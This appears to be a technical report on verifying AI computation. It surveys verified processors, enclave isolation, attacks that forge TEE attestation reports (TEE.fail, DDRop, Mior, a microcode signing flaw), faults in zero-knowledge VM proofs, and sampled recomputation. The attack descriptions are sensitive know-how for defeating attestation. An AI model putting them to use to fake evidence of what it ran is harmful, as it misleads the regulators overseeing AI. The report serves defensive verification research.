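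A constant-time proof can fail on a real chip if the contract is wrong. For example, the verified cryptographic library HACL* assumes that integer multiplication always takes the same time, but on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors it does not. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) avoids this problem by proving that a particular circuit satisfies the contract.

The kind of refinement used in the earlier processor proofs would not rule out timing leaks. An ISA lets the chip choose how many instructions to run before it handles an interrupt. A chip could handle interrupts immediately if a secret bit is 1 and a little later if it is 0. The ISA permits both choices, so the chip would still refine the ISA semantics, but an observer could work out the secret bit from the timing. *Granite* therefore requires such choices to depend only on public information.

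The verified processor is pipelined and has branch prediction, exceptions, interrupts and I/O. The team proved that it obeys its instruction set and that its cycle-by-cycle timing depends only on public data and what the contract allows it to reveal. They combined this proof with a verified checker for constant-time code and applied both to the Salsa20 cipher, compiled with ordinary RISC-V tools. The result is a single theorem in the Rocq prover that the cipher running on this circuit does not leak its secrets through timing. The theorem does not mention the contract, so nobody has to trust that the contract is right.

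Lau explains that the contract initially did not classify writes to certain interrupt registers as public, even though the processor later jumps to the addresses stored in them. The team found this mistake while working on the proof.

The processor is much simpler than a server core. It supports only a small subset of RISC-V instructions, runs one thread at a time, and cannot change its instruction memory.

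### Verified timing isolation of enclaves

Constant-time code deals with leaks from a program's own behaviour, but programs that share a machine can also learn about each other by competing for its caches, memory and other resources. *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a processor design prevents this. Subramanyan and colleagues had earlier verified a model of the Sanctum enclave design rather than a circuit.

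The specification describes an imaginary system in which every enclave runs on its own machine and can communicate only through approved channels. When an enclave stops, the system discards its machine, keeping only listed items such as the registers and the enclave's own memory, and gives the next enclave a new one. The real processor is secure if an observer who sees all its communication with the outside world at every clock tick cannot tell it apart from the imaginary system. Enclaves on separate machines cannot compete for a cache, so the theorem rules out leaks through shared caches and any other shared component of the circuit, without naming them.

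The verified design has two RISC-V cores with four pipeline stages each. It achieves isolation in three ways:

- Each enclave has its own region of memory, and a hardware monitor blocks access to the others.
- The cores take turns using the shared memory, according to a fixed schedule.
- When a core switches to another enclave, it first clears any leftover state that could affect the next one.

The specification has 280 lines and the proof about 13,000. Lau and colleagues later added a better branch predictor in about a day, without changing the proof. Adding caches took them three to four weeks and increased the proof to nearly 18,000 lines.

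The paper also describes a flawed shortcut for clearing a cache, which is to number each enclave switch and ignore cached data marked with an old number. The counter eventually overflows and reuses old numbers, which can make the processor treat stale data as valid again. Tests might never run long enough to reveal this flaw, but it would make the proof fail.

The theorem does not require the processor to compute correctly. A core that calculated 2 + 2 = 5 could still isolate its enclaves perfectly, so a verifier needs a separate proof that the core computes correctly. Some leaks also remain. Other enclaves can find out which enclave is running, and the time needed to clear a core can depend on what the last program did. The designers could make every switch take the same time, but Lau and colleagues warn that this may slow the processor too much.

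### Performance cost and coverage

Lau and colleagues do not report how much their isolation slows programs down. A fixed schedule must slow them somewhat, because a core may have to wait for its turn to use the memory even when the other core isn't using it.

Drean and colleagues measured the overhead on Citadel, a more complex design with two out-of-order RISC-V cores, which booted Linux on a programmable chip. Citadel isolates enclaves and restricts speculation when they access memory shared with other software. The overhead was below 5% on the test programs, which included a small private inference service, and about 0.1% for unprotected software. These protections do not hide a program's total running time. To prevent that leak too for constant-time code, Citadel can turn speculation off, which made a cryptographic library take almost ten times as long.

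A tenfold slowdown would matter little for code that signs an occasional report but would be unacceptable for a service that runs a language model. A designer could therefore give the signing code the strongest protection and the rest of the software protection that slows it less. Citadel's low overhead suggests this could be practical, although Citadel has no published machine-checked proof about its circuit.

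None of this work covers the x86 and Arm processors used in servers, or any GPU. Reineke notes that vendors don't publish enough about their microarchitectures for programmers to guarantee security against side channels. Drean and colleagues say speculative leaks remain an open problem on SGX and AMD's SEV, where application developers have to deal with them. The two verified designs and Citadel also exclude power consumption and other physical side channels, which a machine's owner is well placed to measure.

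## Memory, firmware and the physical chip

An ISA semantics treats memory as a table with one value for each address. If a program stores v at address a, loads from a return v until the next store to a. The rules are looser when several cores share memory, but a load still returns a value that the program put there. Proofs about software rely on this. In a server, however, the processor and its main memory are separate components, and the machine's owner can access the connection between them.

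### Stale and repeated values

TEEs encrypt main memory so that the owner can't simply read it. Memory encryption can offer three guarantees:

- **Confidentiality.** Somebody who sees the encrypted data learns nothing about the contents.
- **Integrity.** The processor notices if memory returns data that it never wrote to that address.
- **Freshness.** The processor notices if memory returns data that it wrote there earlier and has since replaced.

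The rule for loads needs integrity and freshness. Suppose program B uses one word of memory to record whether the current weights have passed their hash check, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. To keep the example small, the encrypted values have two characters.

| Event | B stores | Encrypted value | Load under the ISA | Load if memory still holds the first value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested weights pass the check | 1 | 9F | 1 | 1 |
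| B loads other weights | 0 | 3C | 0 | 1 |
| These weights pass too | 1 | 9F | 1 | 1 |

If the memory kept 9F in the second row, B would read that unchecked weights had passed. Decryption gives no error, because 9F is a genuine encryption of 1 for this address. The table also shows a failure of confidentiality. The same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer who sees 9F, 3C and 9F learns that the third value equals the first. Wilke shows in a doctoral thesis that watching how encrypted memory changes reveals information about its contents.

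To guarantee freshness, a processor can keep a counter for each block of memory and increase it at every store to that block. The chip can't hold all the counters, so they also go into main memory and need protection too. The usual solution is a tree of counters with only the top one on the chip. With 64-byte blocks and eight branches per node, a tree covering 128 megabytes has seven levels and one covering a terabyte has twelve. In the worst case, the processor has to check every level to verify one load.

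The first version of Intel's SGX accepted this cost for a small region of memory. Later designs had to protect whole virtual machines, and their encryption guarantees less:

| Design | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of SGX | yes | yes | yes |
| SGX for large servers | except for repetition | no | no |
| Intel TDX | except for repetition | yes, but weaker in the default mode | no |
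| AMD SEV-SNP | except for repetition | no | no |
| Arm CCA | except for repetition | no | no |

These systems also have access checks that stop other software from writing to protected memory, but the checks do not stop someone with physical access to the memory. The researchers who developed Battering RAM, an attack on Intel and AMD servers, told The Hacker News (2025) that the designs omit freshness checks to protect more memory, and that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. In *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks*, Intel (2025) states that this type of encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or protection against replayed data, if the attacker has physical access.

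TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, let somebody with physical access and control of the operating system extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), these included attestation keys from fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can make false claims about a GPU's work.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with brief physical access and control of the server's software can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors. On Intel TDX, the researchers also ran their own virtual machine with software of their choice, and the processor gave it a valid attestation report with the measurement of a different, legitimate program. They consider this the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks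 Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

### Start-up firmware and the interconnect

The semantics also assumes that a store to an address reaches the part of memory that holds that address. Inside a server processor, an *interconnect* carries each request to memory or to a device. Firmware configures the routes every time the machine starts, and the owner installs much of that firmware. To allow for this, AMD's design treats the BIOS, the main start-up firmware, as untrusted and relies on the security co-processor to set up memory protection.

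In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Mior, an attack that defeated this protection on SEV-SNP when the attacker controlled the hypervisor and the BIOS. AMD has issued fixes. The group's website, XCA, classifies Mior as a software-only attack. In one test, a malicious virtual machine obtained reports that described a harmless one. According to The Hacker News, the attack also worked with ciphertext hiding, a newer AMD option that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. The team tested one recent server processor and considers two older generations potentially affected.

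Some of the same researchers had disclosed a related attack, Fabricked, in April. It too could forge attestation reports and needed no physical access, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes released in November and December 2025 for server processors. Those fixes did not prevent Mior, which exploits a separate flaw. Proofs under an ISA semantics could not have revealed either flaw, because the semantics does not model the interconnect. The formal model of attestation that included start-up steps came closer to covering such flaws.

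DDRop and Mior undermine the claim a verifier wants to establish, that B ran with W. If the company from the first section runs a quantized model inside its own virtual machine and forges the measurement in one of these ways, the report passes all five of the regulator's checks even though that claim is false.

TEE.fail exposes the key, which makes forgery possible. With DDRop and Mior, the genuine hardware signs the false statement, so the regulator can't solve the problem by revoking stolen keys. Measured boot prevents ordinary software from setting R directly, but this helps only if the owner can't change the stored value of R in another way.

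### Microcode

Processors carry out some instructions with microcode, which the manufacturer can replace after sale. Intel and AMD use these updates to fix many of the leaks described in the previous section. The processor is supposed to accept only microcode that its manufacturer has signed. An ISA semantics gives each instruction a fixed meaning, so it describes the processor correctly only if every accepted update preserves that meaning.

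In February 2025 AMD disclosed and released fixes for a flaw in this signature check that let a local administrator load malicious microcode and compromise a protected virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) lists "loss of integrity of x86 instruction execution" among the possible effects. This is a failure of the fidelity link. For example, malicious microcode could make a division instruction return the wrong result for one pair of numbers. The hash of a program that uses division would not change, but a proof about the program would no longer apply to this chip.

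The flaw affected AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update can't fix it completely, because the signature check happens too early. The owner has to install a new BIOS from the machine's manufacturer. A protected virtual machine can then confirm from its attestation report that the fix is in place.

Legitimate updates complicate a proof as well. A proof that a server core obeys its ISA would have to cover the microcode, and each new microcode version would need another check. A rival state would also have to consider who holds the manufacturer's signing key, because that party could change the behaviour of chips already in use.

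A firmware update can remove a guarantee without any attack. Constantin (2026), in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM*, reported that an update had silently turned off memory encryption on consumer AMD chips, but not on the professional versions. Roach (2026), in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*, reported that after complaints AMD promised to restore it in July. The case did not involve servers, but it shows why a verifier needs to know the firmware version as well as the chip model.

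### Why the vendors' replies weaken when the owner is the suspect

| Finding | Access needed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | physical access and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop | brief physical access and control of the host's software | Intel had already placed replay attacks with physical access out of scope |
| Mior | control of the hypervisor and BIOS | AMD: firmware fix dated August 2026, with platform firmware due in December |
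| AMD microcode flaw | local administrator | AMD: fixes for most server processors from December 2024, for Zen 5 servers due in April 2025 |

"Out of scope" means that the vendor never promised protection against this attacker. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to the company's earlier position on physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation. AMD has sometimes made exceptions. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes for a flaw that required physical access and that AMD considered outside the threat model. Its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* combines patches for another flaw with advice to use suitable memory modules and good physical security.

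These replies are reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank mainly fears criminals and other customers, who can't walk into the data centre, and the cloud company wants to keep them out. If a regulator suspects the cloud company itself, it can't rely on the data centre's security, because the company runs it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest staff, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways an attacker could get access. The cloud company doesn't need any of these, because it already has the machine and controls the hypervisor and the BIOS.

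Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Vendors do not claim that much in their documents, but trusted execution environments are often sold as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access. A verifier doesn't have to settle this disagreement about what the products are for, because both sides agree that current memory encryption does not stop an owner who tampers with the memory.

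Intel says that its optional cryptographic integrity mode protects better against some of these attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would prevent an attacker from tampering with other people's virtual machines, but that the attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. A cloud customer might consider that an acceptable improvement, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the virtual machine under examination is the company's own.

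Patches are more useful, because a verifier can reject reports from unpatched machines. But the fixes for Fabricked reached server makers about four months before the public learned of the attack. A company that had discovered the flaw independently could have forged reports before then, and a regulator who kept those reports could not tell them from genuine ones. Unpublished flaws may allow the same kind of forgery today.

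Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation report to find out how well the platform is physically protected, and says that owners can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. This can be difficult in practice. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement by the operator for TDX or SEV-SNP. It describes Proof of Cloud, a separate scheme where witnesses vouch that a machine belongs to a particular cloud. Such evidence would reassure a customer who trusts Google, but a regulator investigating the operator would learn from it only that the operator has the machine.

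The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises users who face this kind of attacker to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they can't trust, and to use confidential computing on dedicated hardware instead. A regulator can't follow this advice because it has to find out what ran on the company's machines. It would need some physical control over them, such as the sealed enclosures that a later section covers.

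Manufacturers can also build physical protection into the chip. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is protecting the back of the silicon in its Versal Gen 2 programmable chips, which are different from the EPYC processors used in servers.

### Chips that compute wrongly by accident

A chip with a correct design and an honest owner can still return wrong results because of a manufacturing defect or wear. Engineers call this *silent data corruption* when the chip raises no error. Attestation doesn't detect it on CPUs or GPUs.

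*Cores that don't count*, a 2021 paper by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, reported a few cores that made calculation errors per several thousand machines. One core made consistent mistakes in AES encryption, which cancelled out when the same core decrypted the text but produced gibberish when another core did. A machine that tests itself can therefore pass even though its results are wrong.

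Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Facebook gave another example that year in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. A faulty core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, but handled many similar calculations correctly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later studied more than a million processors at Alibaba and found faults of this kind in 3.61 of every 10,000.

Meta's 2024 report on training the Llama 3 models says that silent data corruption caused 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. If all the GPUs ran throughout, that is one such interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, an answer that used eight GPUs for ten seconds would have about a 1 in 160 million chance of being affected by such an error. The real rate is higher, because this counts only the errors that Meta noticed.

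So if a regulator finds that y doesn't match B, W and x, a random hardware error is an unlikely explanation. A defective chip is more plausible, since it may repeat the same mistake. The regulator can test this by repeating the calculation on the same machine and on others. A company that blames a defect should be able to hand over the chip.

### Changes during manufacture

Somebody may also change a chip on purpose. After layout, a design passes through a mask maker, a factory and a packaging plant, often in different countries. A proof about the RTL can't reveal a change made at any of these stages.

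Ordinary tests can't rule out a hidden circuit that acts only on rare inputs. A 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

Inspecting the chip may not be enough either. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described a change that could weaken a random number generator while its self-tests passed and the wiring looked normal under a microscope. If an attestation key is made from predictable numbers, an attacker can guess it. In 2014, Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes. A verifier therefore needs an inspection method that can detect the change in question, and the more sensitive methods usually take longer and damage the chip.

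### What inspection can establish

Harack and colleagues found no known way to image a leading-edge chip without destroying it, so a verifier can't examine a server's processor and then put it back into service. They also found no known way to show that two such chips are identical, so a verifier can't inspect one chip thoroughly and extend the result to the rest.

Better methods exist for simpler chips. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of four chips with layout files that they had altered in 40 places. The chips came from older manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Their software found 37 of the 40 differences, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers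 build a circuit, which is few enough for people to check by hand. A leading-edge chip has far more and far smaller cells, and the three misses suggest that the task gets harder as cells shrink.

This method needs the layout file, which chip makers keep secret, and it ruins the chip, so a verifier would have to inspect a random sample and infer the condition of the rest. If 1% of a large stock had been altered and inspection always detected the change, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If only one chip in 10,000 had been altered, a sample of that size would reveal one about 3% of the time. One altered chip could be enough if the company decides which machine is used to respond to the regulator.

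X-rays can show finer detail. In 2024 Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute imaged part of a commercial processor in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres. But they had to cut out a sample only a few micrometres wide, and a server chip is several centimetres across.

A cheaper method is to photograph the circuit in infrared light through the back of the chip, while the chip is still mounted on its circuit board. This works because silicon lets infrared light through, but the package must leave the back of the chip exposed. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, demonstrated the method in 2023. The images show the size and position of large blocks, such as memories, and could reveal a substantial extra circuit. They can't show individual transistors in a modern chip, because the light has a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres and neighbouring transistors in the newest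 chips are only about 50 nanometres apart.

A small chip made with an older process and packaged for inspection is much easier to check than a server processor or a GPU. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that relies on narrow-purpose verification hardware alongside the AI chips. Such hardware could be simple enough for both sides to inspect.

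## Proofs of execution and recomputation that do not trust the chip

A verifier who suspects a server's owner, and cannot inspect the chip well enough to rule out tampering, needs evidence that would be valid even if the chip were compromised. The owner can supply a cryptographic proof of the result, or the verifier can repeat the computation on a machine it trusts.

### How a zkVM ties a run to a program

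A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM) is software that runs a program and produces a short proof of what the program returned. Most of them run RISC-V programs. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, describe the main stages, which begin once the two parties have agreed on a hash of the program:

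1. The zkVM runs the program and records the registers, memory accesses and control signals in a table, the *execution trace*, with one row per instruction.
2. It checks the table against polynomial equations, called *constraints*, which express what each instruction must do.
3. It produces a proof that every row satisfies its constraints.
4. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer, usually much faster than it could rerun the program.

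Take a machine that adds 8-bit numbers. The constraints on a row that adds x and y to get z, with a carry c, are

x + y = z + 256c, c(c − 1) = 0, and z is between 0 and 255.

For 200 + 100, only z = 44 and c = 1 satisfy all three constraints. The last is usually a lookup in a table of permitted values.

A short proof can cover a long trace because the prover combines the constraints into equations between polynomials. If a row breaks a constraint, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree on at most a million points. If the verifier compares them at a point chosen at random from about 2¹²⁴, a false equation has roughly a 1 in 2¹⁰⁴ chance of passing.

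Another constraint requires each row's instruction to appear at that address in the agreed program. The proof therefore supports a statement about one starting state:

there is a run in Sem(s) that ends with y, where s contains B, W and x.

This statement identifies the program, unlike a proof that a chip obeys the ISA, because the hashes fix s and the semantics determines what can follow. A company that has committed to the doubling program from the first section cannot prove that the program returned 9 on input 3. If a faulty or malicious chip computes 9 anyway, the trace breaks a constraint and the verifier rejects the proof.

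The proof does not establish which program the company's server ran first. On input 2, the server could run the squaring program, return 4, and later run the approved doubling program to produce a valid proof. The regulator would still know that the approved program gives this answer (the behaviour link) without trusting the company's chip or attestation key.

The verifier does have to trust the constraints. They use arithmetic modulo a prime number, so a missing condition can let a false result pass. Suppose the prime is 1,009 and the designers forgot c(c − 1) = 0, which limits the carry c to 0 or 1. The prover could then claim that 200 + 100 = 7 by setting c to 549, because 7 + 256 × 549 leaves remainder 300 when divided by 1,009. Wen and colleagues describe a real fault of this kind in a zkVM called OpenVM, where a missing range check let a prover replace the constant 0xFFF in an instruction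 with 0x1FFF.

Such a fault violates *soundness*, the property that every accepted proof describes a permitted run. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can prove every permitted run. Wen and colleagues collected 37 known faults in six production zkVMs, of which 28 violated soundness and 9 violated completeness. Their testing tool found 14 new faults, which the developers have fixed. In three unrelated systems, a program could overwrite register x0, which RISC-V requires to be zero. But the tool missed 12 of the 37 known faults, including seven of the nine in the zkVM SP1. Testing therefore leaves enough uncertainty to make proofs about the constraints worthwhile.

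### The SP1 proofs and the audit

The company Succinct makes SP1 Hypercube, a version of SP1 for 64-bit RISC-V. In October 2025, Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced that the company and Nethermind Security had verified SP1 Hypercube's entire core in Lean against the official Sail model. The announcement listed 62 opcodes, or kinds of instruction. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* went further and claimed "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints".

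The Ethereum Foundation published an audit of these proofs in May 2026. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted 51 opcodes with complete and correct proofs:

| Opcodes | Announced | Complete and correct | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | one vacuous theorem |
| Jumps, branches and related | 10 | 7 | two without a theorem, and one theorem that excluded valid inputs |
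| Loads and stores | 11 | 4 | six unfinished proofs, four of them with the wrong specification, and one opcode without a theorem |

The soundness theorem for ADD, for example, concerns a row of 34 numbers in the ADD table. It establishes that SP1's addition changes a machine state s exactly as the Sail model does if the numbers satisfy the constraints, the row is not padding, and the row's values match s.

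The theorem for SLTI, an instruction that compares a register with a constant, was *vacuous*. Because of a copying error, it assumed that one number in the row was both 0 and 1. No row can meet that condition, and Lean can derive any conclusion from a contradiction. The compiler theorem behind Silver's word counter once had a similar defect. After the error was corrected, the intended SLTI theorem was easy to prove, so the constraints had been right.

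Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof step. Six theorems about loads depended on lemmas about sign extension that contained this placeholder. Sign extension fills the upper bits of a register when the register receives a signed number with fewer bits.

Four of the six theorems also had the wrong specification. They compared loads of two or four bytes with the Sail model's one-byte load. If memory holds the bytes 34 and 12 (in hexadecimal), a two-byte load should return 0x1234, while a one-byte load returns 0x34. Filling in the missing lemmas would not have fixed these four theorems.

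Even the 51 good theorems cover only one row each. Suppose a program stores 5 at an address and later loads from it. A row in which the load returns 7 can satisfy the constraints on loads, because that row contains no record of the earlier store. SP1 matches reads with writes through a separate mechanism, and Succinct's announcement listed that mechanism and the underlying proof system among its assumptions.

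A fault in such an unproved part can let a malicious prover forge a proof. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-40323*, SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 had a flaw in the component that combines proofs of parts of a run. A malicious prover could get this component to accept a partial proof that the ordinary verifier would have rejected. Succinct fixed the flaw in version 6.1.0. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) are working on this layer by translating the Rust code of Plonky3, a library for building proof systems, into Lean, where AI systems help prove it correct.

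The Lean proofs assume that SP1's optional memory protection is off. With it on, the constraints Gunton examined allow a row to run without being checked against the committed program. A verifier relying on these theorems to identify a program would need to check that memory protection was off.

### The JALR fault

SP1 added JALR's offset to the base register and required the sum to be a multiple of 4 without first clearing its lowest bit. In the earlier example, the sum was 0x2005 and the correct target was 0x2004, so SP1 would have rejected a valid jump.

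Gunton's team found the fault by running RISC-V's standard tests, and SP1 passed 62 of the 64. The other failed test was for FENCE, an instruction SP1 has never implemented. The Lean theorem about JALR had not exposed the fault because it assumed that the uncleared sum was a multiple of 4. According to a comment in the code, a newer version of SP1 would make this assumption provable.

The fault affected completeness, so nobody could use it to forge a proof, but the audit notes that it could stop the prover from working. This also matters to a regulator, because a dishonest company could put such a jump in B and blame the missing proof on a software fault. Compilers rarely produce such a jump by accident. Succinct corrected JALR in version 6.1.0.

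Succinct has published a newer set of proofs, *SP1 Lean*. Its soundness proofs contain no unfinished lemmas, and further proofs connect the constraints in Lean with those that the Rust code produces. It also covers links between rows. Five gaps remain in the completeness proofs, including those for multiplication and division, and the project does not yet have an end-to-end proof of the zkVM.

Completeness proofs also protect against soundness theorems that are true only because the system accepts no runs. zkSecurity's *Clean*, about the Lean framework that the newer proofs use, gives the example of a table that must receive a message no other table can send. No run can meet this requirement, so any theorem about all accepted runs is trivially true.

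This case shows that the number of verified instructions matters less than what each theorem assumes and whether a real run can satisfy those assumptions. Readers of any verification claim also need to know which specification each theorem uses, which software version it covers, and whether one theorem connects all the steps. Gunton recommends a few theorems about the whole system, builds that others can reproduce, and testing alongside proof. The audit found the vacuous theorem and the wrong specifications by using an AI agent to list every theorem with its assumptions, so such a review need not take long.

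### The cost of proving inference

zkVMs are already fast enough for some ordinary programs. Succinct says that a cluster costing under $100,000 can prove 99.7% of Ethereum's blocks in real time. A language model does far more arithmetic, so researchers usually write constraints for its matrix multiplications and other operations directly. This removes the binary and the ISA from the argument. The proof concerns F(W, x) = y, where F is the network's arithmetic and a commitment fixes W.

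Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare many such systems and warn that their figures come from different hardware and security levels. Together with newer results, they give an idea of the scale:

| Computation proved | System | Model size | Proving time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |
| A request and answer of 4,096 tokens | Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds |
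| A request and answer of 16,384 tokens | Sable | 32 billion | 397.5 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning a small adapter | VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a cost of 6.4 cents for the 4,096-token proof, where a token is a word or part of a word. The proof takes about 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Sable's own software, and about 90 times as long as computing them with a faster conventional system. It covers the whole answer, including the random choice of tokens using an agreed seed.

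Proving is slow for several reasons. GPUs are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic modulo a prime. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one 16,384-token sequence, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. It also has to keep each calculation below its prime, which is about 2³¹, because an equation can hold modulo a prime and still be false for ordinary integers.

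To avoid variation in floating-point rounding, Sable replaces the model with an integer version with fixed rounding at every step, and the company has to serve that version. The integer version's most likely next token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions, although the integer versions of two newer models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. A regulator should therefore evaluate the integer version itself.

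Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would expose a secret model completely, so the system suits open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg says FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU when it processes 24 sequences together, but by default each proof checks only one token of an answer.

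### Proving a training run

A proof of inference does not show how the company trained W. Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running the step, and a frontier training run has many steps. Baker and colleagues cite an overhead of about 500,000 times for proving such a run. If cost grew in proportion, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

An auditor can instead check the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed set of weights reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. For a 512-token test, proving took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proving time does not depend on the number of training steps, but the proof does not show what data or methods the company used in training.

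Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a different approach in June 2026:

1. Before training, the company commits to its data, initial weights and model design.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results at every step, while monitors on the network record hashes of the traffic between servers.
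3. An auditor picks a step at random. The company reruns it from stored weights, and a zkVM checks that the results agree with the earlier hashes and that randomly chosen operations in the step are correct.

The zkVM would check the GPU's actual floating-point operations, so the company would not need an integer version of the model. The company would have to make training repeatable to the last bit, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%. Keeping the weights from the latest 100 training steps of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 81 terabytes of storage.

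Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of about 2% to 10%. They describe this as roughly five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate, but the two figures measure different things, since theirs counts the overhead on training and excludes the computation needed to produce proofs when an auditor asks for them. Their estimate also depends on checking a sample of the steps, and nobody has measured the complete system. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

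The paper lists thirteen open problems, and the central engineering problem is matching the numbers in a model with the data packets that carry them between servers. When several GPUs in a server share a single matrix multiplication, existing ways of making their communication repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The design also does not yet cover models that route tokens to different expert networks, reinforcement learning after the initial training, or runs across several data centres. These are common in frontier development, so the design makes a good case for more research but cannot yet be used to verify most frontier models.

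### Recomputing a sample

The verifier can avoid most of the cryptography by rerunning part of the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how two rival states could do this. The prover keeps its inputs and outputs and sends the verifier only their hashes. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to a sealed environment inside the prover's own facility. There, each side reruns the computation under the control of a small computer that it trusts.

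The reruns need fast GPUs, which might not be fully trusted by either side. The trusted computer therefore gives the GPU the input but not the claimed output, and compares the GPU's result with the claimed output itself. This prevents a compromised GPU from simply returning the claimed output.

If the data is missing or has the wrong hash, the prover fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the cause could be a technical fault, false information about the settings, or a different computation from the one declared. The draft leaves the procedure for determining the cause to negotiation.

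Customers of a closed model lack the weights, full input and random seed needed for a rerun (Song 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). TOPLOC and DiFR therefore suit an auditor with access to the weights. TOPLOC compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal values, and DiFR reruns answers with the same seed.

### How rounding limits detection

GPUs can return slightly different numbers for the same computation, even when the company running them is honest, so the verifier has to allow some difference. Suppose honest reruns of one internal value differ by up to 0.01. With a tolerance below 0.01, the verifier would sometimes reject an honest company. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would detect a quantized copy that shifts the value by 0.2, but miss a change that shifts it by 0.005.

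Small errors can grow as they pass through a model's layers. Song's system, which proves sampled operations instead of rerunning them, checks each operation separately, using the inputs the company's software recorded for it, so the tolerance has to cover the rounding in only one operation. In tests on five models, the system rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix multiplication. When all of a model's matrix multiplications were quantized, operations accounting for 68.1% of the computation fell outside the tolerance.

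A company could still skip some computation undetected, because a model's attention step gives many earlier words almost no weight, and skipping them could change the result less than ordinary rounding does. On a 4-billion-parameter model, Song found that an ideal cheater could avoid 34% to 55% of the computation this way for inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more internal value reduced this to 19% to 37%. A customer might object to paying for skipped work, but a regulator may not mind if the results stay within rounding error.

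A company can also reduce the noise by making its software repeatable to the last bit, as the training blueprint requires. The verifier could then treat any difference as a mismatch, provided the rerun uses the same kernels on the same type of GPU.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction f of a company's answers came from unapproved weights, and the verifier reruns n answers chosen at random. Each one is honest with probability 1 − f. If every rerun of a dishonest answer reveals the swap, the chance of finding at least one is

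1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1% and n = 3, this is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. To be reasonably sure, the verifier needs many more:

| Share of answers from other weights | Reruns for a 95% chance | Reruns for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
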